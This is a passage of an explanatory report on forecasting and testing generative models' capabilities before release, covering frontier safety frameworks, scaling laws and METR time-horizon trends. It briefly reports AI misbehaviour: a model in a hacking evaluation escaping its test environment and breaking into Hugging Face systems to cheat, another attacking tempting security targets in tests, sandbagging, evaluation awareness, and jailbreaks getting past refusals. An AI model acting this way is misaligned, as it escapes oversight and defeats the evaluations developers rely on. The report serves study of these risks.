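# Predicting and auditing the capabilities of generative models before release

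## What has to be decided before a model is released

A generative model is a program that produces new text, code, images, audio or video in response to a request. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights. These are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model reproduces the patterns in its training examples. Nobody can yet determine everything a model can do by inspecting these numbers, so a developer who wants to know whether a new model could help someone do harm has to forecast, test and judge, mostly before the public gets access.

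Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text or images. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a usable product by training it to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers do this, and sometimes customers can too.

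How a model reaches its users matters as much as how it was trained. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Users can also share adaptors (commonly called LoRAs), small add-on files that specialise an existing model.

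Suppose a developer plans a new model with strong programming skills and wants to know whether it could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. Staff can't answer that until they have a threat model, which is a written account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. In this case, it might describe a person with a laptop and no security training, a company with ordinary up-to-date defences, and the stages between finding a way in and stealing the data. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better that person does with the model than with the tools they already have.

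*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's ability to cause harm to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible to the height of a gate. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or access. An unskilled intruder needs the model to supply nearly every rung, while an experienced criminal group may lack only one. Calling a model "safe" therefore means little without specifying the user and the harm.

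### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Public discussion often confuses a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards. A capability is something the model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, whether or not it does so by default. A propensity is how likely the model is to do something in ordinary use without being pushed. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to stop misuse of a capability, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or limits on access. For the break-in, the capability question is whether the model can complete an attack, the propensity question is whether it would attack systems unasked, perhaps while doing routine maintenance, and the safeguard question is whether a determined intruder can get the model's help despite the safeguards.

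OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains separate evidence on capability, propensity and safeguards for Astra, the first model the company placed at its highest level of cyber capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. To test propensity, OpenAI set very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. To test safeguards, OpenAI used a set of jailbreaks, which are requests built to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

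So Astra was more dangerous in capable hands but also better behaved. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on other safeguards, including automatic classifiers and later detection of abuse, to catch the rest.

A model that refuses to plan a break-in may still be able to plan one, and the most common confusion is to mistake refusal for inability. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and for fine-tuning as part of the tests if the company intends to release the weights. The developer's filters and account bans don't apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and further training can weaken its refusals, so the decision to release the weights depends mostly on what the model can do.

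### The order of the judgement

The judgement starts with a forecast of what the planned model will be able to do. Staff base it on the record of earlier models and on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to its size, training data or computing power. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest on practice systems) in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its framework. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. When the forecast is made, the developer can still change the model's size, its data and the security of the computers that will hold it, or decide not to train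 it at all.

The developer next chooses the training data and can leave material out. The strictest way to do this is concept filtering, which removes every training example that shows a chosen concept so that the model does not learn it. This is hard to apply to the break-in, because the programming knowledge that helps an intruder also helps the people who repair the network. The choice of data is also hard to reverse. The developer can add data after pre-training, but removing the influence of old data is much harder than leaving it out from the start.

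During training, developers save intermediate versions, or checkpoints, and test some of them while they can still stop the run, alter the later training or tighten security. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for checks after post-training runs to see whether a new version has gained enough ability to need a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cautions in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A low hacking score halfway through training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be poor at hacking.

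A model can also be dangerous before release, inside the developer's own computers, so release is the last of several decisions about letting it act. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain material that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, use by staff and release to outsiders.

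The final or nearly final model gets the heaviest testing. Testers try to draw out its strongest performance, which is called elicitation. They usually replace the harmful task with a safer or cheaper proxy task, such as breaking into a practice network instead of a real company's. Automated tests come first because they are quick. Expert attempts and trials with human volunteers take longer but give stronger evidence. At this stage the developer can still change the post-training, the safeguards, the terms of access and the release date, but a new pre-training run would mean starting again.

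Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which the developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or not release the model. At OpenAI, each automated test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel weighs all the evidence rather than relying on any single score, and it can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study.

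The release decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough for the capability found. OpenAI's panel can recommend release, request more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower release terms. The company's leadership then decides. A developer can also delay a release or limit who gets access. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities before widening access for defenders. A developer can still add filters to a hosted model or withdraw it after release, but it can do neither once it has released the model's weights.

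### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

If a model breaks into a practice network once, without help or leaked answers, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. To conclude that it can't break in, testers would have to rule out every method that a user might later try.

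Chance alone can create a wide gap between what a tester finds and what an attacker finds. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see no successes about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), while an attacker who makes 500 will succeed at least once with a probability above 99%. Even 20 straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 14%. These figures apply only to the method the tester used, and a better method could raise the success rate.

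Testers sometimes leave out methods that could reveal more of a model's capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats any one-time effort to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model after release.

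The model can also be a source of error. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may lead it to behave differently than it would in use. Either can make a model appear to lack a capability it has.

Positive results need checking too, though the checks are easier. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, which OpenAI worried had happened when Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious browser-related flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts also watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Even a valid success shows only that the model can do what was tested, and a practice network without active defenders is easier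 to attack than a company that has them.

The asymmetry pushes developers to act before they are sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the top level. It confirmed the finding on 1 September. Had it waited for proof, it would have lost more than three weeks of preparation. Ruling out a threshold is also getting harder to defend. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that doing so confidently for one of its automated AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

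### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve of these frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine. The three best-known frameworks differ considerably on the break-in.

OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only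 a high-level goal. Models at High need strong safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

An ordinary well-kept company network falls under High. The definition does not mention the user's skill, which matters little when the model runs the whole operation. But the framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could help a beginner break into one badly defended small firm and still fall below High. OpenAI addresses harms of that size through its other safety measures.

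The 2025 text also did not yet specify adequate safeguards for Critical, its highest level. It required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until the company had specified them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still used the existing definition when it judged Astra in September.

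Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. These levels cover cyberattacks, among other risks. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added lower Tracked Capability Levels for some other risks, but not for cyber. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level, so that it doesn't reach one unnoticed between full assessments.

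Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, names four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. It has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so Anthropic's other rules cover the break-in question.

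The commitments that developers attach to thresholds have also changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not bind itself unilaterally to the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

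Every developer can make that argument, and the total risk can rise while each cites the others. The frameworks deal with this differently. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer normally approve the risk assessment, but the board and an oversight trust must also approve it if the comparison with rivals plays a major role.

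As METR explains, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers still choose their own thresholds in both cases.

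## Forecasting abilities from computing power and smaller models

A developer can usually afford to pre-train a very large model only once, so forecasts of its abilities must rely on results from smaller or earlier models. Forecasters can estimate fairly accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but they have much more trouble forecasting which tasks it will be able to do. The ability to do harmful tasks is among the hardest to forecast.

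### The law for pre-training loss

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable.

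Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI laboratory DeepMind, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

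The team then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (e^−1.94). Most of the loss is the floor, E. Limited data adds about twice as much to the rest as limited model size does.

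Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can choose between a bigger model (N) and more data (D). DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same computing power as Chinchilla. The loss formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. A small difference in loss can therefore accompany a large difference in score.

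Forecasting a planned model's loss requires knowing its size and the amount of training data, not just the computing power. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run.

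In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, re-estimated the constants. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the formula with its original constants fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, and this rounding was enough to distort predictions. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

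For Chinchilla, the new constants give 1.97, close to the old figure. But the floor is higher and the data penalty is 0.075 instead of 0.163, and these differences matter more the further a forecast goes from the models already trained. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which needs about 200 times Chinchilla's computing power, the old constants give 1.80 and the new ones 1.88, a gap twice as large as Chinchilla's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula as a forecasting tool and found the same weakness. The formula described the original data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew between the models used for the fit and the models to be predicted.

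### What small models can reveal

Very small models take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them, but many researchers have found scaling laws based on them unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced the problem mainly to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and the results were still too noisy with 16. A law appeared with 64 combinations but extrapolated weakly, and it predicted accurately only with 256.

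Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical, since one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Even with careful tuning, the laws can be extrapolated only so far. They held across about one order of magnitude in model size. When the team repeated the fit on separate samples of small runs, the laws agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, largely because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor E. A forecast from tiny models to a frontier model therefore depends mostly on that one poorly measured number.

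Even an accurate loss forecast has to be translated into a forecast of abilities. To do this, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models pre-trained on the same data to equal loss have about equal abilities, even when their sizes, designs or training settings differ. They checked this on several simple tests with two designs of the transformer, the standard type of language model, and the results fell on a common line.

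The relation between loss and ability helps a developer compare two designs, since the one that needs less computing power to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the matching abilities. It is less useful for predicting dangerous abilities. It implies that two models at a loss of 1.9 can do much the same things, but it doesn't predict what a model at 1.8 will do if no model trained on those data has reached 1.8 before. It also fails when the data change, so a developer who adds a large amount of code, or removes documents on a dangerous subject, can't rely on the old relation.

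### Smooth loss and sudden ability

Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and at 70%, less than once in a thousand.

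Each of the two weaker models was one ordinary improvement from the next level, but a developer who looked only at completed attacks would see almost none from either and might conclude that the ability was far off. Real attempts are more complicated, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. But whenever a task requires many steps to go right, gradual improvement at each step can produce a steep rise in the overall success rate.

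Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. They disagree over whether emergence is a property of models or a result of how people score them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarises the dispute. Wei and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) answered that a different metric can sometimes make the jump disappear. In the network example, the share of correct steps rises gradually while the share of completed attacks jumps, although both come from the same model runs.

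Other work suggests that a change of metric can't explain every sudden improvement. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found improvements that stay "stubbornly emergent", a phrase Lourie and colleagues quote. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites Du and colleagues (2024), who connect some jumps to thresholds in the loss itself. On this view, a model's behavior really does change once its loss is low enough.

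The dispute matters to forecasters because testing smaller models can warn of an ability only if some finer measure starts to change before the ability appears. Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jump matters outside the laboratory, because an intruder who needs to complete 20 steps to steal data gets nothing by completing 19. Their argument gives developers a better measure to track, but it doesn't make the dangerous stage arrive more slowly.

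### From computing power to a test score

Forecasters traditionally predict a score in two stages. They first predict the loss from the planned computing power, then convert the loss into a score using a second curve, fitted to existing models. Some versions replace the general loss with the probability a model gives to the correct answers of a particular test. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta used this probability to forecast the accuracy of its Llama 3 models. One advantage of the two-stage method is that the intermediate measure can improve while the score is still at chance. But an error in the first stage carries over into the second, and for tasks without a fixed list of answers, such as writing a program, it is unclear what the intermediate measure should be.

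Working at Apple, Krajewski and colleagues tried to skip the middle stage. They kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and fitted, for each test,

−ln Q = K/C^k

where Q is the score as a fraction of 1, C is the computing power used in training, and K and k are constants for that test. On multiple-choice tests they first adjusted the score for guessing. To see how the formula behaves, take an imaginary test on which models score 30% at one budget and 50% at ten times that budget. Since −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 and −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69, each tenfold increase multiplies the left-hand side by about 0.58. At a hundred times the original budget, the forecast is 67%.

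Their experiments covered 130 training runs, models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 common tests. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the test scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve that allowed for a bend had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points. The two-stage approach also extrapolated less well than the direct formula.

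These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate by a factor of only 6.7. The team also excluded from the fit any run that scored within five points of chance, because such results were too noisy. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves the method with no data to fit when small models can't do a task at all. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated further, using models with a thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's average result on a programming test, although individual problems did not always get easier as models grew.

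Lourie and colleagues (2025) got far less encouraging results when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the score followed the loss in the simple way that the two-stage procedure assumes. On the other 28, larger models got worse, got better and then worse, or improved suddenly, or the results were too noisy or showed no trend.

Small changes in method could also reverse a conclusion. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when researchers measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models looked better when they measured loss on computer code. A common-sense test scaled irregularly in one study but cleanly in another that used the same training data and a different test format. On a third test, the trend vanished only because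 the models' losses covered too narrow a range to show it.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the model design, the data and the token ratio, and chose popular tests on which their models made progress. A developer with a family of closely matched models is in a similar position. Lourie and colleagues took a wider set of tasks without selecting them this way, but their paper draws on only two earlier projects, so 39% is not a general success rate. Still, a forecaster can't assume that a new task will be predictable until the small models show a trend on it.

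Outsiders cannot easily use either procedure because they rarely have a matched family of models. They can instead collect results from many published models and look for a pattern. These models differ in data, design and training method, so the pattern is rougher, but this approach covers models in the form that people use.

### What post-training adds

The laws above describe pre-trained models, but almost nobody uses a model before post-training. Post-training can raise a score a great deal without any change in pre-training computing power, so a forecast from pre-training alone can be far too low. Two developers who start from the same pre-trained model can also end up with very different products.

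In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the attainable score rather than the average score. They gathered results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them open-weight. For each level of pre-training computing power, they estimated the 98th percentile of the post-trained models' scores, which 98% of those models do not exceed. They used a percentile because the single best result is often a fluke. The 98th-percentile scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts low, rises with the logarithm of computing power and levels off.

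The table shows their estimates for 10²⁴ operations, about the amount needed to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. The last column shows the results when they fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

| Test | Subject | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Boundary in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Moved early on |
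| BBH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad specialist knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |

On the four stable tests, the share of new models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but the mathematics boundary rose over time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model based on size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, its estimate of the attainable mathematics score rose from 3% at the start of the record to 94% at the end, while its estimate for MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may reflect longer training, since the comparison fixes the number of parameters but not the amount of data. Even so, a forecaster who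 had treated the early mathematics boundary as a property of model size would have greatly underestimated the scores that later models could attain.

Post-training explains part of the difference between subjects. Pre-trained models already scored close to the boundary on tests of knowledge, so post-training had little to add, but they scored well below it on mathematics and on following instructions. If that pattern carries over to misuse, a forecast based on pre-training would be more reliable for a model's knowledge than for its reasoning on long tasks.

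Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only within the range of computing power that older models had already covered. They showed that it stays stable over time, but not that it holds for a model bigger than any before. A new training method could also raise the boundary suddenly, and the boundary is set so that about one model in fifty exceeds it. That error is tolerable for planning a budget, but not for judging whether any model of a given size could be dangerous, because the answer depends on the exceptions.

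### Forecasts by trend, tested against events

The simplest forecast extends a line drawn through models' results by release date, without using computing power. The best-known example is from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran the models on the same tasks. A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model would still be expected to fail half of the five-hour tasks it was given.

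Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

Earlier forecasts of this trend had mixed success. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, observed that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to shift computing power into reinforcement learning. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

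In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, while the longest horizon had been about five hours when she made the forecast. She considered her numbers much too cautious. By November the measured maximum was 27 hours, which is close to her median, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The forecast looked worse after two months than after ten because a single measurement near the limit of the test is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

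Measurement gets harder as models improve. Most tasks behind the original estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the strongest models soon solved nearly all of them. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. For some long tasks, METR has had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it.

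Two independent analyses examined how much these problems matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

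In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the time-horizon scale using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for a model as they get longer, but tasks above that range do. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means that a constant doubling time for the horizon need not reflect constant progress in the underlying ability.

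The trend also mainly covers work whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks make reinforcement learning easiest to use. METR's latest round included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

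Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do inside each company. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as a description of the work a model can do in a job. They are less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may accept a much lower success rate than an employer would and may be able to choose a task with a clear result, such as extracting secret data from a program.

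Google DeepMind keeps its own index of its models' capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation, rather than to AI speeding up its own development. A forecast based on the steady trend over several generations would therefore have underestimated the model that Google was about to release.

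The most important case of misuse risk is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Someone extending the trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview around the end of 2026.

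Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw in software. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding new flaws, because no benchmark for this still had room for improvement. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

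Whether the model broke the trend depends partly on what the trend is plotted against. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that it did not, given its larger size and the time that had passed, although the renewed ability to build bigger models was itself almost a break. Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that developers keep increasing their computing power at the same rate. Someone who knew the model's planned size might have made a better forecast, but before release probably only Anthropic knew it.

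The vertical axis is also a problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, "seven months ahead" depends on the index chosen and the straight line fitted to it, and another reasonable index could give a different number. The ranking is more secure, since Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of all earlier models at exploiting known flaws.

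### Harmful abilities, which the laws seldom cover

The tasks in these studies are mostly questions about science, common sense, mathematics and general knowledge, with some programming, and hardly any are harmful. A developer who wants to forecast whether a planned model could carry out a break-in or help make a weapon is therefore extending the laws to a new kind of task as well as to a bigger model. The result for the 46 tasks shows how often the relation fails even on ordinary tests.

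The features that make an ability dangerous also tend to make it hard to forecast. Serious attacks usually need many steps, so small models may almost never succeed, even at sizes just below those where success rates start to climb. Krajewski and colleagues had to discard such near-zero results. Post-training can add most to the reasoning and persistence that these attacks require. The developer may also have changed the training data to weaken the ability, in which case models with equal loss may not be equally good at the task.

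Hacking is probably the most favourable case for forecasting, because it has many benchmarks, computers can check the results, and many of the skills overlap with ordinary programming. Even so, the forecast from the trend was about seven months late. At the current rate, task length on METR's software tasks increases almost fourfold in seven months. Many other harms have no comparable series of scores, so forecasters have to rely on related harmless tasks and the model's general level of capability.

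Knowing a model's general level of ability helps somewhat with forecasting. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their six tests to a few underlying factors, only the first rose clearly with computing power. A harmful task that depends mainly on broad competence should become easier as models grow, but one that depends on a specific body of knowledge or style of training may not. Forecasters often won't know beforehand which kind of task they are dealing with.

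Scoring each stage of a task is more informative than scoring only the outcome, and some hacking tests already do this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counts how many steps of an attack on a simulated network a model completes. ExploitBench awards credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to full control. In the 20-step example, such a test would show the rise from 70% to 80% to 90% per step while a count of successful attacks still showed very little. This approach works only if testers have identified the right stages, and a model may find a route that skips some of them.

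This makes a forecast more useful for deciding when to prepare than for deciding that no preparation is necessary. OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach its High level for hacking, which allows for the possibility that a trend predicts that level too late. A developer who instead relies on a low forecast should at least repeat it during training. Epoch AI notes that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much better, so a large part of the unexpected improvement came between two versions of the same model.

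## What filtering the training data does and does not remove

A developer who filters certain material out of the training data can forecast that the model will be weak at what that material teaches. This forecast is narrower than one from a scaling law, which helps estimate how strong a planned model will be. The developer has to choose the filter before pre-training and can't check the forecast on the real model until much later, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers compared smaller models trained with and without the material.

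The main filtering experiments had opposite results for text and images. Text models trained on almost nothing about dangerous biology performed poorly on the subject and improved slowly when later trained on it, but image models could still generate pictures of children after researchers had removed most such pictures from their training data.

### Facts and combinations

A language model can't recall the result of a laboratory experiment unless its training data included the result or enough information to work it out. Specialised facts like this appear in a small share of documents, so a developer who removes those documents removes most of the model's chances to learn them.

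Image models can combine things they have only seen separately. A model that has seen teapots and snow-covered roofs can draw a teapot on a snow-covered roof, even if no picture in its training data shows one. Researchers call this composition, and it is much of what makes image models useful. It also means that a model can still produce a type of harmful image after the developer deletes every example of it, if the model has learned the parts separately. To prevent this, the developer has to remove one of the parts from the training data, and the parts are often ordinary things that appear in millions of harmless pictures.

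### Removing knowledge from a text model

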